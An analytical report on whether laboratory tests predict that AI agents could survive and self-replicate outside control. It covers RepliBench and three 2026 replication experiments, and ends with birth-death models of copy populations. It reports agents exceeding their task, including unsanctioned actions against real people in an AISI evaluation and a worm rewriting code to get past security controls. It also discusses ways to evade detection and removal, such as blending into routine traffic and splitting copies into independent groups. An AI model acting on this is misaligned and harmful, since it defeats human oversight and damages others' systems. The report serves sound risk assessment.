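# Do laboratory tests predict whether AI agents could survive in the real world?

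## What it means for an AI agent to survive outside the laboratory

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called a harness, that lets it browse the web, run commands, write code and keep notes from one step to the next. Researchers test, among other things, whether an agent could copy itself to new machines and keep running there without permission. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023, has tested more than 30 advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 was its first public account of the trends. On tasks meant to measure the skills needed for self-replication, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still judged models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

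The two findings are compatible because the 60% is an average score across separate tasks, not the chance of completing them one after another. The tasks come from RepliBench, AISI's set of 20 tests, of which 11 went into the trend. They are simplified versions of real actions, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require or buying computing power from a cloud company. Models attempted each task ten times, and the score is the average over all the tasks. A model that always obtained computing power and money, but never managed to copy itself or stay on a machine, would average 50% over those four skills and would never replicate. The five best models of the third quarter of 2025 showed some of this pattern, doing well at obtaining computing power and money but struggling to copy themselves and keep their access. AISI pointed out that outside the laboratory, an agent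 would also have to carry out the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The UK government's press release on the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents them as results of controlled tests, not as a forecast or an assessment of the risks AI poses today.

AISI does not appear to have publicly revised its judgement of December 2025, which covers models released up to October 2025. Its most prominent later statement is a letter to the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in November 2026. *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a report on the letter by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, quotes the institute's belief, which it called highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. That concern is about AI companies using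 AI to build their next models, not about agents copying themselves. Stronger models have been released since October 2025, and some have completed the whole replication sequence in simplified tests, according to *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate*, an article in the Indian newspaper Mint about research by the AI company Anthropic.

### Survival and its four requirements

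In this report, an AI agent survives outside the laboratory if it keeps running for weeks or months without an operator's support while others try to remove it. The period must be long because running for an afternoon is little evidence that an agent could last a month. The agent must run without support because one whose owner pays the bills and restarts it after a crash is an ordinary product. Others must be trying to remove it, since a program on a forgotten server may run for years simply because nobody is looking for it.

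Autonomous replication is the narrower ability of an agent to set up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help during the run. An agent could survive without replicating, for instance by continuing to pay for one rented server, and it could replicate but fail to survive if defenders found every copy within a day. Copies help because an agent running on only one machine ends when it loses that machine. How much they help depends on the removal rate, which is the share of running copies that defenders shut down per day.

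Survival makes four demands on an agent.

- **Obtaining computing power.** Every agent needs a machine to run on. If the agent also has to run the language model itself, the machine needs a great deal of memory and, for the larger models, specialised chips.
- **Paying for it or taking it.** Renting requires money, an account and often proof of identity. Hijacking someone else's machine costs nothing in rent, but it gives the owner a reason to look for the intruder.
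- **Making working copies.** Moving the files is only part of this. The copy has to start, find its tools, and be able to do what the original did, including making the next copy.
- **Staying in place.** The agent has to outlast restarts, software updates, changed passwords and unpaid invoices, and then also the people who are searching for it.

RepliBench divides the problem in a similar way, but also tests whether an agent can obtain a model's weights, the numerical parameters that define the model. If the developer keeps the weights secret, an agent would have to steal them to make its own copy. It could download the weights of an open-weight model, which are available for anyone to download and run.

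When AISI introduced RepliBench, it said the consequences of an agent meeting all four demands could range from a minor annoyance, like a very persistent spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. It also warned that the damage might be especially difficult to reverse. That difficulty is the reason to ask about survival as well as break-ins, since an intruder with copies elsewhere can come back after a company has removed it from its systems.

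An agent's ability to survive is separate from its inclination to try without being told to. Tests of ability usually don't measure inclination, because the researchers give the agent its goal. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. Its *Incident Report* of August 2026 later described a cyber evaluation in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. This is evidence that agents sometimes go beyond their task, but much weaker evidence about how long they could survive, since AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it.

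Whether agents could survive outside the laboratory is a question about ability. That ability would matter even if no model ever tried to escape on its own, because a person could tell an agent to spread and then stop supervising it.

### Self-hosted and provider-dependent agents

The four demands affect two kinds of agent differently. A self-hosted agent runs its own copy of a model's weights on hardware it controls, whether rented or hijacked. A provider-dependent agent runs only the harness on its own machine and sends its requests to a company that runs the model as a service.

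A provider-dependent agent can copy itself far more easily than a self-hosted one. Anyone can download many of the common harnesses, so the only files unique to an agent may be a few text files containing its instructions and notes. Almost any cheap server can run the harness with those files. A self-hosted agent must also copy its model's weights. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, and the receiving machine must be able to run it at a useful speed. Smaller models are easier to copy and run, but they are generally less capable.

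A provider-dependent agent, however, is easier to remove than a self-hosted one. It stops when the company cuts it off, and closing one account disables every copy that relies on it, so defenders do not have to find the machines. The company does have to recognise the agent's requests among those of its ordinary customers, and an agent with accounts at several companies would lose only part of its capacity at each closure. No model provider can shut off a self-hosted agent. Defenders have to reach the machines themselves, through their owners, the hosting companies or the network, and any copy they miss keeps running. Changing the model does not help either because, as AISI noted, developers cannot patch the weaknesses of an open-weight model once it runs on other people's hardware, and others can cheaply remove its trained-in refusals.

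An agent that hosts itself has to use a less capable open model unless it steals the weights of a leading closed one. Drawing on external data, AISI estimated that freely available models were four to eight months behind the closed frontier in late 2025. The eight-month figure came from the measure based on long tasks, which is closer to what survival requires. A lag of that size delays a capability but does not prevent it. An agent might also use a strong commercial model for as long as its accounts last, then switch to a weaker open one. Evidence about how quickly companies close accounts is therefore relevant to the first stage, and evidence about how quickly owners remove it from their machines to the second.

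### External validity

External validity is the degree to which a test result holds in the setting one cares about. Researchers usually establish it by trying the same thing in that setting. AISI did this for part of its biology work. It graded laboratory protocols that models had written, then had some of the protocols checked in a real laboratory to see whether the grades were valid. Nobody can responsibly do the same for survival, because it would mean releasing an agent that is hard to remove. Researchers instead work mostly in a sandbox, an isolated test environment that they build and control, and have to infer from the results how an agent would fare outside it. That inference involves three separate questions.

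**Does the skill carry over to an unfamiliar setting?** *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares agent tests with wind tunnels. Engineers can compare two wings in a tunnel because they hold the airflow constant, but the results may not apply in conditions they have not tested. An agent's score likewise depends on its harness, environment, grading method and budget, as well as on the model. In a task with many steps, a small early difference changes what the agent sees next, and the effect can spread through the rest of the attempt. The paper is about comparing agents fairly and does not discuss replication, but its point is quite relevant to a task as long as survival.

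AISI's own results from 2025 show how much the form of a test can matter. The best models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, which are meant for someone with up to three years of experience. AISI also tested models in a cyber range, a mock network where an attack has nine stages. It examined the first three stages and found that models increasingly completed the easiest one, but success on the other two remained low. These results do not set a limit on what later models can do.

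Outside the laboratory, an agent faces administrators who watch for intruders, companies that ban accounts, banks that check for fraud, and eventually police. A sandbox contains these obstacles only if somebody builds them in. RepliBench has simplified versions of some, such as identity checks. AISI also lists more ordinary obstacles (delay, cost and the difficulty of making systems work together) among the reasons why test results may not generalise.

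A laboratory test may leave out opportunities that an agent would have outside. The agent could have weeks rather than the hours a test run allows. It could try many machines, change its approach after a failure, or find a person willing to help. It might also have a better harness than the one the testers gave it. AISI says that it may be underestimating what models can do at their best, because it often cannot fine-tune them (train them further for the task), does not give them the largest possible computing budget, and does not always build a harness for the purpose. Two weeks of work on one model's harness raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, and the best harness reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the budget that an unimproved one needed.

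A simple case shows how the last two questions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose researchers connect two machines in a sandbox and leave the second unguarded. An agent on the first breaks into the second, installs a copy of itself and starts it, and the researchers record a success. On a company's network, an administrator might have noticed the unusual load that same afternoon and wiped the machine. The test left out this obstacle, so it overstates the agent's chance of surviving.

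Now suppose that the second machine is well protected, and the researchers record a failure when the agent can't break into it. Outside the laboratory, the agent could try other machines. If one machine in a hundred had a weakness the agent could use, and the machines were independent of each other, an agent with a single target would fail 99% of the time, while an agent free to try 500 would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one weak machine. The test leaves out these other targets, so it understates the agent's chance of getting a foothold. Many sandboxes leave out both the administrator and the other targets, and we can't tell from the score alone which omission matters more.

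Two positions follow from this. The first is that laboratory results overstate an agent's chances of survival. Agents succeed on simplified steps, on undefended machines, whereas survival requires completing all of the steps in a row and then holding out for weeks against people who learn from each encounter. AISI's judgement of December 2025 is in line with this position.

The second position is that laboratory results understate what agents can do. A test allows a limited budget, a few targets and often a harness that nobody has optimised. An agent outside the laboratory can make as many attempts as its resources allow, and needs to succeed in only one place. In the same publication, AISI supports this position by warning that it may be missing the upper limit of what models can do.

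## Replication tests of 2026 and what their networks left out

RepliBench tested the steps of replication one at a time. In 2026 three research teams tested more of the steps together. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, had agents break into a server and install a working language model on it. A team led from the University of Toronto released a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) into a mock company network and let it run unattended for a week. Anthropic tested whether small models could run on cheap household devices and spread between them.

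These experiments leave little doubt that some agents can replicate in a sandbox. But the networks had very few obstacles, and each team removed different ones, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

### Breaking in and installing a working copy

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs of the Palisade experiment. Most runs used two simulated machines on an isolated network. One held the agent and the files of a language model, and the other ran a web application with one weakness the researchers had planted. The researchers gave the agent written instructions to break into the second machine and set up a full copy of the model and its harness there, without further human involvement. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests, whether or not it could attack another machine.

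Success rates rose quickly with newer models. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4, released seven months later, succeeded in 33% of runs.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Full control of the target | Model files copied | Model started | Model answered |
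|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |

All three models took full control of the target almost every time. The planted weakness was too easy to show which model was better at breaking in, so these runs are no evidence that newer models are better at breaking into well-defended machines. The newer models did better at the work after the break-in, which was moving very large files, installing the software that runs a model, and getting the model to respond. This ordinary system administration is close to what AISI's best models of 2025 still struggled with.

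The percentages leave out runs the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs. Counting those refusals, it produced a working copy in 15% of its runs. Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring what a model can do, especially for open-weight models, whose refusals others can train away.

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so in the 81% of runs where Claude succeeded, it copied an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from the Chinese company Alibaba. These provider-dependent agents therefore created self-hosted agents that were less capable than themselves. When Qwen broke in and copied itself, it succeeded in 19% of runs, so a chain of copies that began with Opus 4.6 would continue at Qwen's level. Air and colleagues ran the closed models to estimate how well open-weight models might do as they catch up.

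The open-weight results are better evidence about replication itself, because those models did copy their own weights. The largest model was not the most successful. Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33% of runs, and it needs only one data-centre graphics processor (GPU), which rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. Starting from machines that an agent had set up, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India, using a different weakness each time. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the experiment. Such a chain is therefore possible, but a single demonstration is not enough to estimate a success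 rate. The researchers had rented and prepared all four machines, and had arranged for each copy to find its next target under the same name.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets had no firewall for web traffic, no limit on repeated requests, and no software to detect intruders. Each application held login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do. Each target had a GPU with enough memory and enough free disk space for the model, and the agent knew its address. The researchers think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers that have suitable GPUs and are also reachable and weak enough to break into, a step their experiment did not test.

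Some features of the test worked against the agents. The researchers used general-purpose harnesses and did not train any model for the task. When an open-weight model broke in but failed to finish, it was usually because a transfer timed out or its context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) filled up. Both look like problems a better harness could reduce. The test was also harder than earlier ones because the agents had to break into the target. The studies behind Fudan University's 2025 claim that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate, for example, gave the agent access from the start.

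### A week on a network of 33 machines

The agent in the Palisade experiment knew which machine to attack, but the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had to look for its targets. The researchers built a network of 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's, with servers, workstations and small connected devices. The worm started on one infected machine, with no information about the others.

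A traditional worm exploits a fixed list of weaknesses and stops spreading once owners have patched them. This one used a language model to examine each machine and work out an attack for it. The model, an unmodified open-weight release from 2025, was small enough to run on a single GPU. The paper attributes much of the worm's success to its harness, which divided the attack into phases, recorded failed attempts, and gave the model technical information it lacked.

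The team ran the worm 15 times for seven days each, without human intervention. In an average run, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. The longest line of descent reached seven generations.

Guan and colleagues say the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats the figure. That percentage is wrong because it divides the 23.1 exploited machines by the 31.3 vulnerabilities the worm had identified. Dividing by the network's 33 machines gives 70%. The researchers' figure for replication, 61.8% of the network, is correct.

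The worm got this far even though only 44% of its individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded. Most of the failures came from faulty attack code rather than a poor choice of attack. When one copy failed, another could try the same machine later, and the copies shared passwords they had found. This is direct evidence that a test with one attempt at one target can understate what an agent achieves with time and repetition. The worm still spread rather slowly for a worm, taking over about three new machines a day across the whole network. Its spread was steady at first, then slowed as only the difficult machines remained.

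The researchers also tested the worm on weaknesses that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. Given public documentation, the worm took control of three machines with these weaknesses in 41 of 67 attempts. Defenders who are slow to fix new weaknesses are therefore still at risk, even if they have fixed last year's.

The network made the worm's task easier. Every machine had at least one weakness the worm could exploit, a density the authors call artificial. None had antivirus software, an active firewall, or software that detects and blocks suspicious activity. Trevor Horwitz, who is responsible for information security at TrustNet, told TechTarget that security tools, old systems and inconsistent configurations would make spreading harder in a real company. Security tools would certainly slow an agent down, but old and inconsistently configured systems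 could just as well help it, since they are a common source of weaknesses.

More important for survival, nobody removed any copies of the worm. Guan and colleagues write that disabling some infected machines would not neutralise it, because the remaining copies would keep running and could reinfect the cleaned machines. This follows from the worm's design, but the 15 runs did not test it.

In the main experiment, the worm also could not lose access to the model it used for reasoning. The team had too few GPUs to equip every simulated network, so all copies sent their requests to a shared pool that the researchers operated, and none had to set up the model itself. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm set up the model in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The researchers argue that the shared pool did not inflate the number of infected machines, although it may have made the spread faster.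 That argument is reasonable for spread but does not extend to survival, because outside the laboratory the machines that run the model are the ones a defender would want to shut off.

To avoid helping criminals, the researchers gave the worm no means of covering its tracks, reducing its network traffic or resisting removal. Someone building such a worm for real use would probably add these abilities, so the experiment understates how well a worm of this kind could do against defenders. Stealth would not have raised the 70% figure, though, because nobody was watching the network.

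The copying result has a similar complication. The worm started a copy on 88% of the machines it controlled, but it relied on tools that the researchers had written for the purpose. Without them, the model kept making errors when it tried to install its own software. An agent acting on its own initiative would have to write such tools first, whereas a person who releases a worm can supply them, and every later copy inherits them. In The Standard's interview *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, stressed that a human still launches the agent, even if it then replicates without help.

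The researchers had not told the worm to improve its own code, yet on several occasions it rewrote parts of that code after a failed attempt, sometimes to get past a machine's local security controls. This is a small sign that minor obstacles would not always stop it, but it is little evidence of how the worm would fare against an opponent who also adapts.

### Household devices as hosts

Both experiments depended on GPUs, which are uncommon among the machines an intruder could reach and tend to belong to organisations that monitor them. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, instead studied cheap connected devices, which are numerous, poorly secured and rarely monitored. Its results, published on 12 October 2026, come from several separate experiments, none of which showed a model both running on such devices and spreading between them by itself.

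In one experiment, researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a single model across all of them. The model was Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). No box had enough memory for the whole model, so each held two of its layers and passed its results on. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day, which an agent reading long command outputs would use up quickly. The experiment showed that such hardware can host a fairly capable model, but the researchers divided up the model themselves, and an agent would have to arrange this without help.

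In another experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, set up a model on eight of nine types of unfamiliar device, from small developer boards to Mac computers, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. The researchers then let each generation of the agent leave notes for the next about what had worked. The success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, according to Volný's Czech article *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. The same article reports that setup took 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one, so even an agent that never failed would need more than a day for each new copy.

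Only the last experiment covered the whole cycle of finding a device, copying files to it, starting a model there and moving on. It used eight simulated Android devices in a sealed-off part of Google's cloud, which the researchers had left without password protection. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the cycle. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also do so.

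GLM-5.2 is far too large for a TV box. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan American commentary, notes that it ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device. As in the Palisade experiment with Claude, one model did the work and a different one was installed on the new machine. Anthropic had also found that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence, so there is little reason to expect that the small Llama models could have continued alone. Anthropic warns that a replicator spread over many devices would have no central point to shut off, but in this experiment the server running GLM-5.2 was such a point.

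Anthropic calls its result an upper bound on real-world success because the break-in was trivial. The Russian article *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) explains that the researchers left that step out on purpose because earlier work had already shown that small models could exploit weaknesses. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, they also write that "the floor and the ceiling" do not yet cross, which appears to mean that the smallest model able to complete the cycle is still larger than the largest model that insecure devices can run.

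Even a very large number of hijacked devices would supply limited computing power. Anthropic used the example of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under common control) with more than two million devices, most of them TV boxes. At 15 boxes per copy, the botnet could hold about 133,000 copies of the model. Volný puts the devices' combined computing power at no more than that of about 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU. The copies would be widely scattered, but each would run extremely slowly.

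### The forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic expects small models to reach the required capability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Small replicators that carry their own weights would follow soon after. In September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet within a year.

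The forecast is that small models will reach the level of GLM-5.2 in the test with eight simulated devices and no passwords. If this happens, a small model will be able to complete the cycle under those conditions. The extrapolation does not cover whether it could find weak devices on the open internet and break into them, or how long its copies would last.

Palisade's results lend some independent support to the trend. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B produced no working copy in 25 runs, and its successor of the same size produced four in 31. Four successes are not many, but Qwen3.6-27B's 16 successes in 48 runs also fit the trend. The Toronto worm also completed the cycle with a model that fits on one GPU, although it needed an elaborate harness. All of these models are still much too large for a single TV box, and one spread over 15 boxes would have to succeed at a tiny fraction of its test speed.

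Outside experts disagree more about when self-replicating models will arrive than about whether they will. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, said he would have expected to be really worried around the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, a co-author of a well-known study of the Mirai botnet, also believes that self-replicating models are coming, but he considers it completely open whether they will take the form Anthropic describes or have the same consequences. A date within months is plausible for the test result, but the experiments provide no basis for dating real-world survival, because none of them measured how many copies an opponent would remove.

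### Size, traffic and the missing off switch

Critics of the Palisade experiment objected that its targets were poorly defended and that the model files were large. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he expected the outcome to look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. He also said that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new machine would be conspicuous. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins said that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present.

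The figure of 100 GB is realistic for the larger model in the Palisade experiment, whose weights take up about 119 GB. Transferring them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection at full capacity would take about 16 minutes. An administrator who monitors traffic has a good chance of noticing the transfer, and afterwards the GPU would be running something its owner had not started.

Air and colleagues reply that detection is harder than it sounds. Large transfers are routine on servers used for machine learning, which are the only servers such an agent could use. The agents also moved the files differently from run to run. In some runs, without any suggestion from the researchers, they downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public site for open models, so the files never had to pass from one victim to the next. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies take a median of 10 days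 to detect an intrusion.

The last comparison makes the agent seem harder to detect than it is. The 10 days are a median over intrusions in general, and many intruders try to avoid detection. An agent that downloads 119 GB and then runs a GPU around the clock gives its victim more to notice than an intruder who copies a few documents. The argument about routine traffic is stronger, at least for companies that handle large models every day.

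The Toronto experiment suggests another way around the problem of size: not sending the model to most of the machines. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having GPUs. Copies on the other 28 consisted of the harness alone and sent their questions to a model elsewhere. A worm built like this transfers large files only when it takes over a GPU machine, and it can infect devices that could never run a model. But it is less independent than a fully self-hosted agent, because if defenders find the few machines that run the model, all the other copies stop working until they can reach another machine that runs it.

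Using a smaller model is the most direct answer to the objection about traffic. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 4 GB, so copying it would attract far less attention than copying 119 GB. But models of that size have not completed the whole cycle in Anthropic's tests. At the moment, owners tend to watch the machines that can run a sufficiently capable model, and the devices nobody watches can run only weak or very slow models. An agent's prospects would improve considerably if small models became good enough to complete the cycle on those devices.

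The other reply to the critics is that a rogue AI might be hard to stop even after it is detected. Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade, told the Guardian that the world is quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more cautious in the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*. He said that if an AI had spread to many machines and didn't need any company's servers to run, defenders might not find a single switch that stops it.

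A fully self-hosted agent has no central off switch, but that does not necessarily make it hard to remove. A model divided among 15 boxes depends on every one of them. If each box were switched on and connected 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be available together only 46% of the time. An agent could keep spare copies of each part, but it would then need more devices to do the same amount of work. Bailey told Engadget that dividing the model among devices in this way makes the term "self-replicating" somewhat misleading.

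On the other hand, the owners of such devices would struggle to remove an intruder. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that many of the devices cannot be repaired after a flaw is found, and that the only way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one. A hijacked TV box may therefore stay open to the same intruder for as long as it is plugged in. Anthropic's experiment also left out this advantage for the copies, since it did not follow them over time.

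Some of the reaction concerned Anthropic's motives. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration", and said that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Anthropic's competitor Meta, objected that the capable model had run on separate servers while the simulated devices were deliberately left open. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026), an opinionated article that quotes him, adds that the alarming version of the story combines two unconnected experiments.

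These criticisms are accurate about what Anthropic demonstrated, and the company had conceded most of the facts behind them. They are weaker against its claim about where small models are heading, which rests on the rate of improvement as well as the TV boxes. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology treats the post as a hypothetical more than a prediction. She said nobody yet knows how likely such an outcome is: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". The experiments support about the same conclusion. They make it likely that installing a working model on a new machine will soon be a minor obstacle for many agents, but nobody has measured how long the model would stay there.

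The table compares the obstacles in the three experiments. For Anthropic, it covers the test of the whole cycle, not the TV boxes.

| Real obstacle | Air and colleagues (Palisade) | Guan and colleagues (Toronto) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | No, the agent knew the address | Yes, but every machine had a weakness | Yes, among eight devices |
| Breaking in | Yes, one easy planted weakness per target | Yes, varied weaknesses of kinds common in real networks | No, the devices had no password protection |
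| Finding hardware that can run the model | No, every target had suitable GPUs | Partly, five of 33 machines counted as GPU machines | No, the capable model stayed on its own server |
| Copying the attacker's own model | Yes for open-weight models, no for Claude and GPT | Only in a separate test | No, the agent installed a smaller model |
| Paying for machines or passing identity checks | No | No | No |
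| Security software or people watching | No | No | None reported |
| Someone removing copies | No | No | None reported |
| Lasting for weeks | No, the chain across four machines took under three hours | No, each run lasted seven days | None reported |

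## From a test success rate to a chance of survival

The three replication experiments of 2026 measured how quickly agents copy themselves. Survival also depends on how quickly defenders shut the copies down, and nobody removed any copies in these experiments. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its attempts will still die out if defenders shut down its copies faster than it replaces them. If nobody checks the machines, an agent may spread for months even if only 10% of its attempts succeed.

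A success rate alone is not even enough to calculate how fast an agent copies itself, because the speed also depends on how often the agent tries. Suppose one agent tries once a week and succeeds 80% of the time, while another tries once a day and succeeds 20% of the time. The second agent would average 0.2 copies a day, compared with about 0.11 for the first.

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) work out the success rate that a population of agents needs to grow. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, a success adds κ copies on average, and the population loses a share μ of its existing copies in the time one attempt takes. The population grows only if *q* is greater than μ/κ. If each success adds one copy, a success rate of 20% is enough as long as fewer than 20% of copies are lost per attempt. Losses include copies that use up their computing budget and copies that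 defenders find.

Crawley and Tanaka count a copy only if it is running and can help to make more. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate in Palisade's test is a poor predictor of growth, because the Qwen copies the model installed replicated far less reliably.

Palisade also built a public simulator that projects the number of copies from its measured copying times and success rates. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Opus produces 13,000 copies within 12 hours in the simulation, which means doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets and appears not to account for copies being removed, and the researchers call the result an upper limit.

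### The birth-death model

Population biologists often use a linear birth-death model, in which every member of a population reproduces and dies at constant rates, independently of the others. If we apply this model to agents, each running copy makes new working copies at a rate of *b* per day and is shut down at a rate of *d* per day, so a copy lasts 1/*d* days on average. A population that starts with *n* copies has, on average, *n* × e^((*b* − *d*)*t*) copies after *t* days. This average grows if *b* is greater than *d* and shrinks if *b* is less than *d*.

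A population can die out even if *b* is greater than *d*, because defenders may shut down the founder before it has made its first copy. Let *x* be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The next thing to happen to this copy is either removal, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or copying, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). After copying there are two lines of descent, and both disappear with probability *x*². This gives the equation

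*x* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *x*² × *b*/(*b* + *d*),

whose solutions are 1 and *d*/*b*. The smaller one is the correct probability. Extinction is therefore certain if *d* is at least as large as *b*, and otherwise has probability *d*/*b*. If a population starts with *n* independent copies, all *n* lines have to disappear, which happens with probability (*d*/*b*)^*n*. Tavaré (2025), in *Birth and death processes in phylogenetics and population genetics*, gives the same results, along with a formula for the chance that a population has died out by a given day.

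### A worked example

If a population of agents would double every five days with no copies removed, then *b* is (ln 2)/5, or 0.139 copies per day. The five days are an assumption. Anthropic has said that parts of the process could take days on weak hardware, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* gives the company's estimate of the initial doubling time as roughly a day.

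With a doubling time of five days, copies must last more than 1/0.139 = 7.2 days on average for the population to grow. The table shows the results for three assumed average lifetimes.

| Average life of a copy (assumed) | Size of the population, on average | Chance that one founder's line dies out | Chance that ten founders' lines all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Halves every 11 days | 100% | 100% |
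| 10 days | Doubles every 18 days | 72% | 4% |
| 20 days | Doubles every 8 days | 36% | Below 0.01% |

If copies last 10 days on average, a single founder will probably fail and ten founders will probably succeed, even though each copy is equally good in both cases. Most failures come early. A single founder's line has a 72% chance of eventually dying out, and a 64% chance of dying out within the first 30 days. A population that survives its first few weeks is usually large enough by then that bad luck is unlikely to wipe it out.

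Survival as defined in this report does not require growth. If copies last 5 days on average, the population is certain to die out eventually, but one that had somehow reached 1,000 copies would still have about an even chance of lasting another 100 days. An operator who launched one new copy every day could maintain an average of about 16 copies indefinitely at this removal rate, but that population would not count as surviving because it would depend on the operator.

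How long copies need to last depends heavily on how fast they multiply. If their number doubled every 53 minutes, as in Palisade's simulation, they would need to last only 76 minutes on average. If it doubled every 30 days, they would need to last 43 days. An average life of 10 days would therefore be more than enough at the faster rate but far too short at the slower one.

### When copies do not fail independently

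The 4% in the table applies only if defenders have to find each copy separately. If ten copies use the same account with a model provider, they all stop when the provider closes the account. Copies on different machines may also depend on one coordination server or share a software flaw.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that a single action removes every copy in a population. Then at most 37% of populations last 100 days, and at most 2.6% last a year, whether they have ten copies or ten million. For a large population, this risk matters far more than the loss of individual copies.

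An agent could reduce the risk by dividing its copies into groups with nothing in common, for example with different providers and models. With two such groups, each facing a 1% daily risk, the chance that at least one lasts 100 days rises to 60%, but the chance that at least one lasts a year is only 5%. The odds of survival would be considerably better if the surviving group could rebuild the other, because defenders would then have to remove both within a short time.

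Agents that are easy to copy tend to be more exposed to shared failures. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes this trade-off for provider-dependent agents, which rely more on outside resources. In the model, these agents have a high *b* but also a high chance that one provider's decision stops many of them.

Self-hosted agents share fewer weaknesses, but they do share some. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that patching, isolating machines and cancelling stolen login details would still block the Toronto worm's routes to new machines. Changing one password could slow many copies of the worm at once, because they shared passwords.

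Copies can also help one another, in which case assuming independence understates their chances. Crawley and Tanaka model agents that search together for a way into new machines, so larger groups are more likely to succeed. In one of their examples, a group of 16 succeeds in 10% of attempts but would need 20% to replace its losses, so it shrinks. A group of more than about 463 would grow, even with no improvement in the individual agents. Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect.

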